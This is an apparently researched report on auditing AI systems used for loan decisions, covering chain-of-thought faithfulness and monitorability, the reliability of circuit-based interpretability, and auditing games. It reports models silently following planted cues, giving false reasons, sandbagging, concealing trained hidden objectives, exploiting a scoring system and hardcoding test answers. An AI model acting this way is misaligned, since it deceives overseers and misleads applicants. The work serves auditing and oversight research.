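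Dhoot and colleagues tested this by replacing the plain cue with one that a model had to work out, such as arithmetic whose result pointed to a wrong option. Silent following fell to about chance for most of the 11 models. GPT-5.5's rate fell from 38 percentage points above the baseline to 5. Claude Opus 4.8 still followed the harder cues fairly often, but nearly always said so. The highest rate of silent following was 17 points above the baseline, for Qwen3.5-122B, on a somewhat different cue. The experiment can't show whether the models were unable to work out the cue silently or were less inclined to follow it once they had written it out.

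Whether a task needs written reasoning depends on the model, and the auditor can measure it as

necessity = accuracy with reasoning − accuracy when the model must answer at once

Most of the models needed written reasoning to multiply large numbers. The necessity score for this task was 0.44 to 0.56 for GPT-5.5, but never exceeded 0.12 for Opus 4.8. Suppose the lender's model is right on 90% of ordinary letters with reasoning and 88% without. It hardly needs the reasoning, so the reasoning offers little assurance about how it decides. If the model is right on 85% of applications with five loans and irregular pay when it reasons first, but only 60% when it doesn't, it probably relies on the written calculation for those applications.

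An auditor can check this more directly by editing the model's written reasoning. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) describes cutting the text short, removing steps and inserting errors, and argues that the difficulty of the task shapes how much the reasoning matters. At the lender, the auditor could change "debts are 35% of income" to "debts are 55% of income" in the model's text and let it continue. If the recommendation stays the same in case after case, that sentence isn't affecting it. The vendor has to let the auditor edit the text midway, which not every product allows.

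Written reasoning is useful even when it is imperfect. *Monitoring Monitorability* found that watching a model's reasoning catches more misbehaviour than watching its actions alone, and that longer reasoning is typically easier to monitor. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) recommends monitoring reasoning alongside other safety methods, but warns that the opportunity to do so may be fragile. Finding a factor in the reasoning is much better evidence than not finding it. If 21 refusals cite a colleague's opinion, the lender can find this breach of its policy by searching the text.

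This argument supports monitoring better than it supports explaining decisions to applicants. A monitor that catches four out of five breaches is useful, but if one in five decision letters gives the wrong reason, the applicant who receives it isn't helped by the accuracy of the other four. Barez and colleagues used a language model to classify 1,000 research papers that used chains of thought. They estimate that 21.7% of the papers, including 3 of the 13 on law and finance, relied on chains of thought as accounts of how a model reached its output.

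### Less reasoning to read

The argument from necessity gets weaker as models get better at reasoning without writing. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (November 2026) examined two indirect measures of how easily someone can monitor a model, namely what it can do with no written reasoning and how well it can control what its reasoning contains. Models did more without writing when they had lower *perplexity*, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. (A model that gives each actual next token a probability of 0.08 has a perplexity of 1/0.08 = 12.5.) The first stage of training directly lowers perplexity, so ordinary progress also improves models' ability to reason without writing. Some changes to network design improved this ability too, while reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models could increase models' control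 over their written reasoning.

OpenAI calls both stand-ins imperfect, and a model that can solve a problem silently may still write out its working. Dhoot and colleagues found that models mostly did. Even when a model could decode a cue without writing anything, it followed the cue silently in at most 30% of cases. They suspect that this habit comes from training and that different training could remove it. OpenAI still expects models to become harder to monitor in this way, and its safety report on its Astra model, quoted in the forum post *astra is hard to monitor*, records a decline in monitorability from earlier models.

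In December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models before release, described the same trend in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). The institute found that the most advanced models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning. The accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* by Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), concludes that many properties that make monitoring possible are weakening, some faster than the institute had expected.

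A loan letter is a fairly easy problem for these systems. A newer model may give the lender steadier recommendations but less informative reasons, so the auditor should repeat the planted-cue test after every upgrade.

### Training models to report causes

Developers could try to train models to give accurate reasons. Most attempts have used planted cues, because removing a cue shows whether it affected the answer. The gains may not extend much beyond such cues. Karvonen and colleagues cite a method by Hase and Potts (2026) that produced gains of 35 percentage points with planted cues but only 2 points on more general questions.

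Karvonen and colleagues instead used the edits that their CHIVE pipeline had already tested on real prompts. They showed a model its own earlier response and asked whether a particular edit to the prompt would have changed it, yes or no. They determined the correct answer by running the model on the edited prompt. After training the small model Qwen3-8B on about 37,000 of these questions and the much larger Qwen3.5-397B on about 40,000, they asked both models about planted cues, which the training had not targeted. The table gives the share of correct answers, calculated from the paper's error rates. Half the correct answers were yes, so guessing would score 50%.

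| Model | Cue | Before training | After training | Claude Opus 4.8 as outside reader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | User's own opinion | 50% | 87% | 78% |
| Qwen3-8B | Hint at an exam answer | 50% | 65% | 83% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | User's own opinion | 50% | 56% | 65% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | Hint at an exam answer | 59% | 72% | 80% |

Results improved in every row, as did predictions about new kinds of edits, including edits to prompts from a different source. But in three of the four rows, an outside model given the same transcript still did better than the model that had written it. Even after training, the large model identified only 11% of the cases in which the user's opinion had changed its answer.

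Karvonen and colleagues also tested whether a model can predict its own behaviour better than another model trained on the same data. They trained Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B on identical data about Qwen's behaviour, then did the same with data about Llama's. Neither model predicted its own behaviour better than the other model predicted it. Li, Guo and colleagues had found such an advantage in the same two models, using planted cues. Karvonen and colleagues can't explain the difference, though they suggest that the effect may be fragile or may need more data when the questions are more varied. Until the conflicting results are resolved, the lender has no reason to assume that a model's account of itself contains information an outsider couldn't learn.

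A yes-or-no prediction is of little practical use, since the auditor can run the edit and see the result. An open explanation would be more useful because it could reveal a cause that nobody had thought of. When Karvonen and colleagues trained models to give such explanations, the large model correctly attributed its answer to the cue 68% of the time, up from 59%, and the small one did not improve. On other behaviours, the new explanations helped weak models predict what would happen but misled strong ones, because the explanations contained confident, specific claims that were often wrong. The training can also change the behaviour it is meant to describe, in which case the model has learned to explain how it behaved before the training.

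Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, describe a different approach, which rewards reasoning for being informative about the answer that follows it and needs no labelled causes or monitor. They report that it made reasoning useful again in three models where it had become harder to monitor, and made other models' unsafe responses easier to predict. But the reasoning the lender reads can be informative and still incomplete. If the model writes "debts too high" before every refusal and never before an approval, the reasoning predicts the recommendation perfectly but doesn't show that the model refused some applicants because of a colleague's note.

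## Checking accounts of a model's internal mechanism

The vendor may offer to look inside the network instead of relying on the model's written reasons. Suppose its engineers report that the model refused an applicant because "a circuit of 40 components in the later layers compares debts with income". (The vendor's report and all figures for the lender are illustrative.) A *circuit* is a subset of a network's components and connections said to carry out one behaviour. The vendor could put this report in the technical file that EU law requires, and it sounds more objective than the model's own explanation. But engineers make many choices in producing such a report, and in a large 2026 test on a small model, different reasonable choices usually led to different reports.

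According to *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025), an internal account specifies both what algorithm the network carries out and where. In the vendor's sentence, the algorithm is comparing debts with income, and the location is the 40 components. The auditor has to check both claims, since the model could compare debts with income somewhere else.

### How researchers build an internal account

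A *probe* is a small classifier that researchers train to predict a fact from a network's activations. If a probe can predict from one layer whether an applicant's debts exceed 40% of income, that information is present in the layer, but the network may not use it.

Researchers can measure how much one component matters with activation patching, which Huang and colleagues used to trace the effect of wording. Suppose the log-odds of approval are 2.0 for a letter with low debts and −1.0 for the same letter with high debts. An engineer reruns the high-debt letter but gives one component the activations it had on the low-debt letter, and the log-odds rise to −0.4. The patch closes 0.6 of the 3.0 gap, or 20%, so the component seems to carry some of the information about debts.

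*Circuit discovery* does this, or a faster approximation, for every connection in the network and keeps the connections with the largest effects as the circuit. The components are usually attention heads, which move information between tokens, and MLP blocks, which process each token separately. Researchers then switch off everything outside the circuit and measure how much of the behaviour remains.

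Since most neurons respond to several unrelated things, researchers often translate activations into more readable units first. A *sparse autoencoder* does this with

reconstruction = D · φ(E · h + b) + c

where h is the list of activations at one layer. The matrix E expands it into a much longer list of *features*, φ sets most of them to zero, and D turns the remaining few back into an approximation of h. Another language model usually labels each feature by summarising the texts that activate it. A *transcoder* has the same design but imitates what an MLP does to its input. Both are *replacement networks*, readable stand-ins for part of the model.

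| Method | What it measures | What researchers infer |
|---|---|---|
| Probe | How well a classifier predicts a fact from activations | The network represents the fact |
| Activation patching | How far the output moves when a component gets activations from another input | The component carries the information that differs between the inputs |
| Circuit discovery | How well a small part of the network reproduces the behaviour | That part is the mechanism |
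| Replacement network | Which features are active, and how closely they reproduce the activations | The network computes with the labelled concepts |

The inferences can fail even when several measurements agree. Quirke (2026), in *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*, studied attention heads in three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. In one model, removing a small set of heads damaged answers to sums with clock times, and a probe could read the type of task from those heads. Restoring the leading head's activations on the question repaired 82% of the damage. To test whether that head held the instruction to add, Quirke moved its activations from an addition question into a subtraction question. This raised the log-probability of the addition answer by 1.21, but activations from another subtraction question raised it by 1.34, so the head carried something more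 general than "add". No head tested this way transferred its supposed operation cleanly, though the full test covered only about 8 of 15 combinations of model and task.

Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, found a similar problem. Setting 12 selected neurons to zero cut a small model's preference for the right answer to questions about capital cities by 27%, while zeroing 12 random neurons had almost no effect. The effect of zeroing the selected neurons also carried over to new questions. But when Yavuz replaced their activations with those from other capital questions, the preference hardly changed, because the neurons' outputs were nearly the same whatever the question was. The model's preference depended on these neurons, but there was no sign that they held information about Paris or any other answer. An engineer at the lender's vendor could easily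 mistake neurons like these for neurons that detect debt.

### Would a second analyst reach the same account?

Two competent auditors who examine the same system should reach compatible conclusions. *Explanation Multiplicity* (Mahale, 2026) tested whether circuit discovery meets this standard, using GPT-2 small, a language model from 2019. The model's task was to complete sentences such as "Anna and Tom went to the bank, and Tom gave the form to", where the right answer is the name that has appeared only once.

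An analyst has to choose what quantity the search should explain, what to put in place of a switched-off component, how to construct the contrasting sentences, how to score a circuit, how strict a size threshold to set, which sentence template to use, and which random sample of sentences to run. Mahale took every option for these seven choices from published software and planned to run all the combinations. Every run with one of the seven search objectives crashed, which left 15,840 combinations, or *specifications*. Of these, 7,561 produced a circuit that met the threshold and 8,279 did not.

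A fixed program then turned each circuit into a statement for a technical file. Each statement recorded which layers dominated the circuit (early, middle or late) and how widely the circuit was spread (sparse, moderate or distributed). Mahale didn't use a language model to write the statements, because its own variability would have added to the disagreement.

The flip rate here is the chance that two different specifications lead to different statements:

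F = 1 − Σ n(c) · (n(c) − 1) / [N · (N − 1)]

where N is the number of specifications and n(c) is the number that led to statement c. For example, if five of ten analysts say "early", three say "late" and two say "middle", the sum is 20 + 6 + 2 = 28, and F = 1 − 28/90, or about 69%.

For GPT-2, F was 73.2%. The specifications led to nine different statements, so F couldn't have been much above 89% even if the specifications had been split evenly among them. The most common statement, that the behaviour depends on early layers and is distributed, came from 41.1% of specifications. The second most common, that it depends on late layers and is sparse, came from 28.5%. An official who received one of these statements from the provider and the other from an independent expert would have no way to tell which to believe.

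Mahale proposes that a provider should be allowed to file a statement only if

π* ≥ 1 − α

where π* is the share of specifications that lead to the most common statement, and α is the disagreement a regulator will tolerate. Even with a tolerance of 20%, π* would have to be 80%, almost twice the observed 41.1%. A simpler statement written for people affected by a decision, with only two possible versions, reached 72.9% and also failed.

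Agreeing on one of the choices in advance would help only a little:

| Choice that all analysts make the same way | Remaining flip rate |
|---|---|
| How to score a circuit | 59.4% |
| What replaces a switched-off component | 70.1% |
| What the search tries to explain | 70.2% |
| Size threshold | 70.7% |
| How to construct contrasting sentences | 70.9% |
| Sentence template | 72.3% |
| Random sample of sentences | 73.1% |

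### Large circuits and small ones

Much of the conflict between "early" and "late" comes from the size of the circuits, which ranged from 10 to 10,000 of the network's 32,491 connections. All circuits with 5,000 or more connections led to the claim "early and distributed", and Mahale's counts imply that they account for about 87% of such claims. So early claims typically describe a large part of the network, and late claims a small one. Both could be accurate, but someone reading a filing that omits the size threshold couldn't tell.

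Mahale therefore removed size from the statements and compared only circuits with equal numbers of connections. The flip rate dropped to 27.1%, still above the 20% threshold Mahale had set in advance for a serious problem. Randomly chosen circuits of the same sizes disagreed more often, on 38.2% of pairs, so the discovered circuits do contain information about the model. However, 2,692 very large circuits lower the 27.1% average because they never disagree with others of their size. With the original statements, equal-sized circuits with 10 to 2,000 connections, which are small enough that someone might hope to understand them, disagreed on 34% to 58% of pairs.

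The headline figure of 73.2% counts unusual combinations of settings as heavily as popular ones, so it is not the chance that two real analysts would disagree. Real analysts may mostly keep their software's defaults, in which case they would agree more often, but only because they shared those defaults. One of the four scoring methods is also overrepresented, supplying 52% of the surviving circuits.

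The study covers one small, old model and one task, and a single author designed the statements. Mahale planned to repeat it on a second small model, Pythia-160m, but had not done so by August 2026. The study is strong evidence that an auditor should ask what happens under other settings, but it gives little indication of how often the answer would change for a modern loan model.

### Do different circuits compute the same thing?

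The analysts may be describing the same mechanism in different ways. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted 75 circuits from five models for a simple task, repeating a sequence of tokens seen earlier. Circuits found with rare tokens looked different from those found with common ones. But connections found with one kind of token usually helped with the others too, and in all but the smallest model a shared core achieved at least 99% of the circuits' performance. The same tests did detect a difference in small networks they had trained to follow two separate rules. The researchers conclude that discovery methods pick one of many interchangeable circuits, and call the apparent difference *phantom specialization*.

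Mahale tested this explanation by checking whether pairs of circuits got the *same* sentences right. Their results matched 60% of the time, but circuits that accurate would match about 59.7% of the time by chance. Cohen's kappa was 0.015, and Mahale concluded that the circuits are not interchangeable.

This doesn't fully answer the objection. The smallest circuits were about 51% accurate, which is close to chance when choosing between two names, and two circuits performing at chance will succeed on different sentences. Their low kappa shows that many accepted circuits don't perform the task, but not that GPT-2 performs it in several ways. The largest circuits were right about 95% of the time and still tended to fail on different sentences. This is better evidence for Mahale's view, but so few failures reveal little about how the circuits get the other 95% right.

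A circuit can pass the usual tests for being the mechanism without being the only one that does. In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) searched GPT-2 for circuits on the same task and penalised the search for reusing connections. They found two that each chose the right name every time with the rest of the network switched off. One had 1,158 connections and the other 1,289, but they shared only 96. Removing either one reduced the rest of the network to roughly guessing, even though over 90% of the other circuit was still there.

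A search over more than 32,000 connections might assemble a working circuit that the full model doesn't normally rely on. The penalty alone doesn't explain the result. In 20 runs without it, 6,560 connections appeared in at least one circuit, but only 20 appeared in every circuit.

The safest conclusion is that the vendor can report *a* circuit that reproduces the refusals, but can't say that the refusals depend only on these 40 components. If the vendor's claim doesn't depend on whether two circuits with different parts count as one mechanism, that question matters less to an auditor.

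### Why there may be no unique account

Méloux and colleagues showed that more than one account of a network's mechanism can fit perfectly, even when researchers can check every possibility. They trained a tiny network, with two hidden layers of three neurons each, to output 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. They found 85 circuits in the network that performed the task perfectly. On average, each circuit's neurons could be interpreted as logical steps in 536 consistent ways. They also started from two candidate algorithms and searched the network for parts that matched either one. This search found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm.

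Larger networks had many more explanations, with the median rising from 38 to 910,000 as the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five. Training a network on several tasks at once reduced the number, at least up to four tasks. A language model is both far larger and trained on far more tasks, so we can't tell from these toy results how many explanations it has.

Chen and colleagues give a theoretical reason to expect that many very different sets of connections can produce almost the same output, if each connection adds its own contribution. Suppose 40 connections each contribute between 0 and 1. There are about 1.1 trillion ways to choose a subset, but only 40,001 possible totals when rounded to three decimals, so on average 27 million subsets share each total. A real output has many dimensions, which makes such matches rarer, but a real network also has many more connections. Their theorem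 assumes that contributions add up approximately linearly near the input, and that the winning answer leads by enough that a small difference in the total would not change it.

Choosing the smallest circuit wouldn't reliably identify a single explanation. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) notes that finding minimal circuits is computationally intractable, and that without minimality anyone can create a new faithful circuit by adding a part that does nothing. Different small circuits can also produce the same effect. Yavuz asked three models questions such as "What is the capital of the country with the Eiffel Tower?" and replaced 12 neurons' activations with those from a question whose answer was simply "France". This made the models prefer the intermediate answer, such as "France", in 28 of 32 cases. In 17 of those 28, either of two non-overlapping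 groups of neurons could produce this effect alone.

Méloux and colleagues discuss the pragmatic reply that an explanation may be good enough if it predicts what the model will do and lets people control it. Physicists, for example, use two formulations of classical mechanics that posit different quantities but make identical predictions. This standard works for an engineer who wants to stop the model from changing its answer when a question is rephrased. It works less well for an applicant who asks for the main reason for a refusal, if one valid account names debts and another names employment. The auditor can accept several accounts as long as they agree on what would have changed the decision.

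### Readable features and reworded letters

Replacement networks have an additional problem, because their features describe a stand-in that only approximates the model. Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, tested whether these features stay the same when a sentence is reworded. They compared the 20 strongest features before and after rewording, using replacement networks for five families of models. In the worst cases their attacks found, replacing one word with a synonym preserved roughly 11 to 18 of the 20, averaged over a model's layers. Rephrasing the whole sentence preserved about 5 to 14.

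Some of this change may be accurate, because a faithful stand-in should show a change when the model's behaviour changes, and GPT-2 changed its own next word after 21% of the one-word replacements. The paper's opening example replaces "someone" with "somebody" in a request about how someone could "culture a sample". All four biological features vanish from the top eight, but only after the researchers searched among blends of the activations for the most damaging point, which need not correspond to any sentence a person could type.

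The paper's formal part concerns how far the replacement network can differ from the model on a set of activations that includes those from reworded versions of a sentence. The replacement network is *δ-equivalent* to the model on this set if, for every member, no number in its output differs from the model's by more than δ. Ladner and Althoff prove that their procedure is sound: if it confirms a δ, that δ holds for every point in the set, including the infinitely many that nobody tested. The proof requires the set to be a box, with an independent range for each activation. The procedure can fail to confirm a correct δ.

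The procedure could certify bounds for single layers, mostly in GPT-2. In an early layer, the autoencoder's error stayed below 1, about as much as rewording moved the model's own activations. The errors were larger in later layers. Retraining one autoencoder to tighten the bound reduced its certified error by about 90%, but the procedure could still guarantee the survival of only two or three of the top 20 features under every change in the set.

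The researchers can't yet certify a whole model because they built each layer's box from sampled activations. They would have to prove that every output from one layer's box falls inside the next layer's box, and for one GPT-2 layer the box was about five times too small. Even a perfect stand-in could lack a feature for something that matters, such as an applicant's ethnicity, and an auditor reading the features would miss it.

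Ladner and Althoff also cite two findings directly relevant to the second-analyst test. Autoencoders trained on the same model and data learned different features, and automatic interpretability scores for the features were similar for trained and random networks. A plausible list of labels is therefore weak evidence that the vendor has found the model's own concepts.

### Claims that an experiment can settle

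Some narrower guarantees are already possible. Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, rerun a discovery method on many random subsets of the example inputs. They keep a connection only if it appears in more than a share τ of the runs, exclude it if it is absent that often, and otherwise abstain. If each run deletes every example with probability p, the decisions they do make stay the same after any r changes to the examples, where

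r = log(1.5 − τ) / log p, rounded down

With τ = 0.9 and p = 0.9, this gives r = 4, so another analyst could add, remove or replace any four examples without changing those parts of the circuit. In GPT-2, circuits built this way needed up to 80% fewer connections with no loss of accuracy. But the guarantee covers only changes to the examples, not a change of scoring method, which was the choice that mattered most in Mahale's study. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) proves a different property, that a circuit agrees with the full model across a continuous range of inputs, but demonstrates it only on vision models.

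He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The price of knowing how a network computes*, ask which claims about a mechanism a finite experiment can establish, and how many interventions it takes. Their answer depends on D*, the information that an average intervention provides against the closest mechanism that would make the claim false. If D* is zero, no amount of data will help. This can happen with purely behavioural tests, because two networks can give identical answers and work differently inside. If D* is positive, a procedure that wrongly accepts a false claim with probability at most α needs on average at least

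ln(1/α) / D*

interventions. Suppose the vendor claims that copying the activations of certain attention heads from one letter to another transfers the recommendation more than 90% of the time. If the true rate is 94%, D* is 0.94 · ln(0.94/0.90) + 0.06 · ln(0.06/0.10), or about 0.010. With α = 5%, the auditor needs at least about 290 interventions. At a true rate of 92% the minimum is about 1,260, because halving the distance to the threshold roughly quadruples the cost.

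When He and colleagues followed the common practice of estimating success rates from a sample of prompts, they accepted claims that were false by half a percentage point 38% of the time with 100 prompts and 16% of the time with 2,000. With their own procedure, they accepted none of these claims in 3,600 trials. They then applied it to seven models with up to 7.6 billion parameters and certified 220 of 223 claims, using between 32 and about 45,000 interventions for each.

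These successes don't contradict Mahale, because He and colleagues fixed the intervention, the threshold and the population of prompts before testing each claim. Analysts can get a reliable answer to a precise question and still disagree about which question to ask. An auditor needs only one example to show that some set of three heads is enough, but must rule out every smaller set to show that three is the minimum. Testing all pairs of heads in a model took 100,000 to 300,000 interventions. Neither result shows that the set is unique.

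An account of a model's mechanism may also stop being accurate when the vendor retrains the model. He and colleagues examined ten training runs of Pythia-160m that differed only in their random starting point. All were 91% to 99% accurate at the name task, but one attention head was enough in two runs, while others needed two or three, and in one run the smallest set found had five.

### Rules for reviewing interpretability claims

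Lan, Oozeer and colleagues (2026), in *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable*, describe two peer-reviewed papers that gave contradictory accounts of the same behaviour. A third paper later found both partly right, but the first two had used methods too different to compare. Lan and colleagues propose a public platform where researchers could post replications, failed experiments and criticisms at any time, since these now tend to get lost in chat servers and forum threads. Experts would turn recurring lessons into guidelines, and a tracking system would record which experiments and assumptions each claim depends on. If a later experiment undermined an assumption, an auditor could see which claims were affected.

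This would take years and a steady supply of volunteers, but Mahale's procedure could start sooner. The provider lists every setting a competent analyst could defend, with a published source for each, and publishes the program that turns circuits into statements. It then reports π*, the flip rate and the number of runs that produced no circuit. If the lender's vendor lists 60 settings and 51 of them lead to "late layers", π* is 85%, which passes at a tolerance of 20% but fails at 10%.

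The provider could pass too easily by listing only settings whose results agree, so the auditor should be able to add others. A vague statement would also pass, since every analyst would agree that "the model uses several layers". Agreement doesn't make a statement true either. All 60 runs could identify components like Yavuz's 12 neurons, which the model needs for every question and which don't explain any particular answer. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) describes a circuit as a product of the analysis as well as the model, and observes that researchers seldom report how uncertain their circuits are. Reporting π* would correct that omission, but the auditor would still need tests of cause and effect.

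The lender's auditor has only black-box access and can't run those tests alone, so the vendor has to supply the results or let an outside specialist obtain them. Without them, the auditor can still use the vendor's account to choose which facts to change in a letter, but the audit report shouldn't present it as the reason for any refusal. Lan and colleagues warn that passing a checklist can give a false sense of rigour, so a missing item should count heavily against an account, while a complete set should only earn it a closer look. The auditor should ask for:

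1. **A claim that could be wrong.** It names the model version, the kind of letter, the components and what they supposedly compute.
2. **Results under other settings.** These include the runs that found no circuit, and some settings that the auditor chose.
3. **An independent repeat.** A second analyst gets the same model and tool but doesn't see the first analyst's circuit.
4. **Replacement as well as removal.** Engineers swap in activations from other letters, with both the same and different debts, and compare the effect with that of random components.
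5. **A test of exactly what the vendor listed.** Bayat Makou and colleagues found that keeping all the outgoing connections of a circuit's components, instead of only the selected ones, raised its apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points.
6. **Removal in groups.** Chen and colleagues could remove any one of three important connections from GPT-2 and keep at least 99.8% accuracy, but removing any two cut it to about 31%.
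7. **A search for rivals.** If a circuit with mostly different parts works equally well, the vendor has to drop the word "the" from its account.
8. **Checks on feature labels.** The vendor reports the stand-in's error, tests the labels on reworded letters, and trains a second autoencoder to see whether the same features appear.
9. **Enough interventions.** The vendor states the threshold, the number of prompts and the chance of accepting a false claim.
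10. **Predictions on new letters.** The account has to predict which changes of fact will reverse a recommendation, and do so better than a simple rule such as "high debts mean refusal".
11. **A repeat after every update.** A retrained model may give the same recommendations with different components.

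## Testing whether internal access helps an auditor

An imperfect account of a model's mechanism could still be useful if it led auditors to faults they would otherwise miss. White-box access costs the lender money and the vendor some secrecy, so the auditor should know how much it adds before asking for it. Researchers have measured this by hiding faults in models and comparing auditors with different tools. Auditors who questioned a model well usually did at least as well as those who also looked inside it, though internal tools helped with some models and some faults. (All figures for the lender remain illustrative.)

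### Hiding a fault on purpose

In an *auditing game*, one group trains a hidden behaviour into a model, and another group that doesn't know what it is tries to find it. The organisers know the answer, so they can score each attempt and compare tools:

gain = success rate with the tool − success rate of the best black-box effort at the same cost

Suppose the vendor makes 20 copies of the loan model and plants a different rule in each, such as approving anyone who mentions a certain employer. Auditors with black-box access spend two days on each copy and find 9 of the rules. Other auditors use a tool that reads activations, spend three days on each copy and find 12. The extra day could explain the difference. If the black-box auditors also find 12 when given three days per copy, the tool has not increased the number of rules found.

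Extra time is easy to notice, but better questions are not. An auditor with a new tool often asks the model new questions too, and those may be what exposes the fault. Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026), in *Pando*, call this the *elicitation confounder*. They also prove a limit on how much a tool can add. Let D be the decisions the auditor has seen, V the model's own explanation, W the tool's output, X a new input and Y the model's answer to it. If A is the best possible accuracy in predicting Y, then

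0 ≤ A(D, V, W) − A(D, V) ≤ √(½ · I(Y; W | D, V, X))

The last term, the conditional mutual information, measures how much W reduces uncertainty about Y for someone who already has D, V and X. If it is 0.005 (in natural-log units), the tool can raise accuracy by at most 5 percentage points. If the tool only repeats what the transcript shows, it adds nothing. The lower limit of zero assumes an ideal analyst, who would ignore a useless readout, but a real auditor may be misled by one and do worse.

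An auditor's briefing can matter more than most tools. In *Audit tools of the trade* (Slater, Lundqvist and colleagues, 2026), one AI model invented scenarios to tempt another into cheating on impossible coding tasks, and a panel of judges scored the cheating from 1 to 10. When the auditing model could read records of the other model's past behaviour, the average score in one pairing rose from 1.7 to 6.1. Most of the increase also appeared when the auditing model got only the abstract of a related paper. In another pairing, giving the auditing model a real codebase for inspiration lowered the score from 4.8 to 1.3. None of these tests involved looking inside a model. The effect of the records disappeared when Slater and colleagues framed the same behaviour differently, so a tool's apparent gain could also depend on the particular set-up.

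### Three teams out of four

Marks and colleagues ran an early auditing game with human teams in 2025. They trained a model to exploit flaws in the system that scored its answers, and then trained it to conceal this aim. Three of the four teams found the hidden objective, and the team that failed was the only one without access to the model's parameters and training data. Because the successful teams had both, the result doesn't show how much access to the parameters helped.

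*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) cites another game, from 2025, about *sandbagging*, which means deliberately doing badly on a test. Black-box access was not enough to identify the sandbagging models. The paper also points out that human games are hard to repeat, because a team that has learned the answer can't play again, so the researchers used an AI agent as the auditor, which can start afresh every time.

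### Fifty-six models with something to hide

AuditBench contains 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions or inventing citations. For each behaviour, the researchers trained some models on conversations that demonstrated it and others on 40,000 invented documents that described it. They then trained every model not to confess. The milder method gave the model evasive answers to imitate, and the stricter one also penalised confessions.

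The auditor, Claude Haiku 4.5, questioned a model until it had written 25,000 tokens, then made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour. A run succeeded if any guess was right. The auditor completed 16 runs for each combination of model and tool. With ordinary chat alone, it succeeded in 35.5% of runs.

The best three tools were all black-box. One makes the model continue a raw piece of text instead of answering in a chat, another has it write the user's next message, and the third forces it to begin its answer with chosen words. Used by hand, they gave no improvement. When a second AI model wrote many varied prompts for them, success rose to 58.0%, 53.2% and 51.6% respectively. (The comparison isn't quite at equal cost, because the 25,000 tokens don't include what the tools produce.)

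Whether white-box tools helped depended on how the models had been trained. On models trained with documents and the milder method, the average success rate rose from 40.2% with chat alone to 46.9% with one of five white-box tools. On models trained with conversations and the milder method, it stayed at about 34%. On models trained with the stricter method, white-box tools lowered the success rate by 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points. One tool, which alters activations to make a model more honest, lowered the success rate across all models to 22.3%. The altered models often confessed to faults they did not have, and the agent wasted time on these false confessions.

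Two cases show why it matters to compare a tool with the best alternative. One model was sceptical of AI regulation whenever a conversation turned to specific laws. The agent found this in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone and in 8 with a sparse autoencoder, whose features pointed it towards AI policy. But it found the behaviour in 15 runs by forcing the model's first words, with prompts from the second AI model. Another model praised everything Anthropic researchers showed it and treated other people normally. No white-box tool helped, but when the model had to write the user's messages, it produced users who said they worked at Anthropic.

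Sheshadri and colleagues also describe a *tool-to-agent gap*, in which a tool provides relevant evidence but the agent doesn't use it. In one case, the features related to the input format of programming competitions, a good clue that the model was faking solutions by hardcoding the expected test answers. The agent responded by asking general questions about puzzles and missed the clue. A more capable agent might have made the connection, so some of these results may reflect Haiku's limits more than the tools'.

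The lender's auditor should also be careful about what to conclude from an unsuccessful search, because methods differ in how often they find planted rules. Suppose the auditor initially thinks there is a 5% chance that somebody planted a rule in the loan model, and would never accuse a clean model. If the method finds 87% of such rules, as the best black-box tool did on the easiest models, an unsuccessful search lowers that chance to 0.7%. If it finds 22%, the average across tools on the hardest models, the chance falls only to 3.9%. The auditor can't tell which case applies without knowing how the rule was planted. AuditBench also can't be used to check the assumption about false accusations, because it contained no clean models.

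### When the model gives a false reason

Zhong and colleagues tested whether tools for inspecting a model's internals become more useful when the model's own explanations are missing or wrong. They trained 720 copies of a small model, Gemma 2 2B, to make yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to buy a car, from ten facts. Each copy followed a hidden rule that used one to four of the facts. Some copies learned to state the true rule, some learned to state a false one based on entirely different facts, and the rest were not trained to explain their decisions.

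An AI analyst saw ten decisions, sometimes with the output of one tool, and had to predict 90 more. The table gives its accuracy.

| What the analyst saw besides ten decisions | No explanation | True explanation | False explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 75.0% | 73.0% | 75.0% |
| The model's stated reasons | 76.4% | 81.8% | 73.1% |
| Gradients | 77.9% | 75.8% | 77.6% |
| Relevance patching, a refined gradient method | 79.7% | 79.4% | 78.7% |
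| Sparse autoencoder features | 74.9% | 72.0% | 74.9% |
| Circuit tracing | 73.3% | 70.7% | 75.5% |

When the model explained itself truthfully, asking it for its reasons worked best. Otherwise, the two gradient methods helped most, adding roughly 3 to 5 percentage points. The other internal tools did not reliably help.

Zhong and colleagues attribute the difference to the factors that influence each tool's scores. Whether the rule used a fact accounted for over half of the variation in that fact's score with relevance patching, but at most about 2% with the other kinds of tool. The *logit lens*, for example, converts a middle layer's activations into likely next words, and its scores depended mostly on which fact was being scored. Such a tool can detect that the model has read "income" without showing whether income affects the decision.

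Two further results make the gradient methods less attractive to the lender. First, a simple program that looked for short rules consistent with the ten decisions scored 77.1%, 76.3% and 78.5% in the three columns without any internal access, though it had the advantage of knowing what form the rules took. Second, relevance patching helped most when the analyst had few decisions to learn from. With only three, it led the plain analyst by about 10 points when explanations were absent or false, and the lead shrank as the analyst saw more decisions. But the lender's auditor can run thousands of letters. Gradients would be more useful where each test is expensive, or for choosing which facts to edit first.

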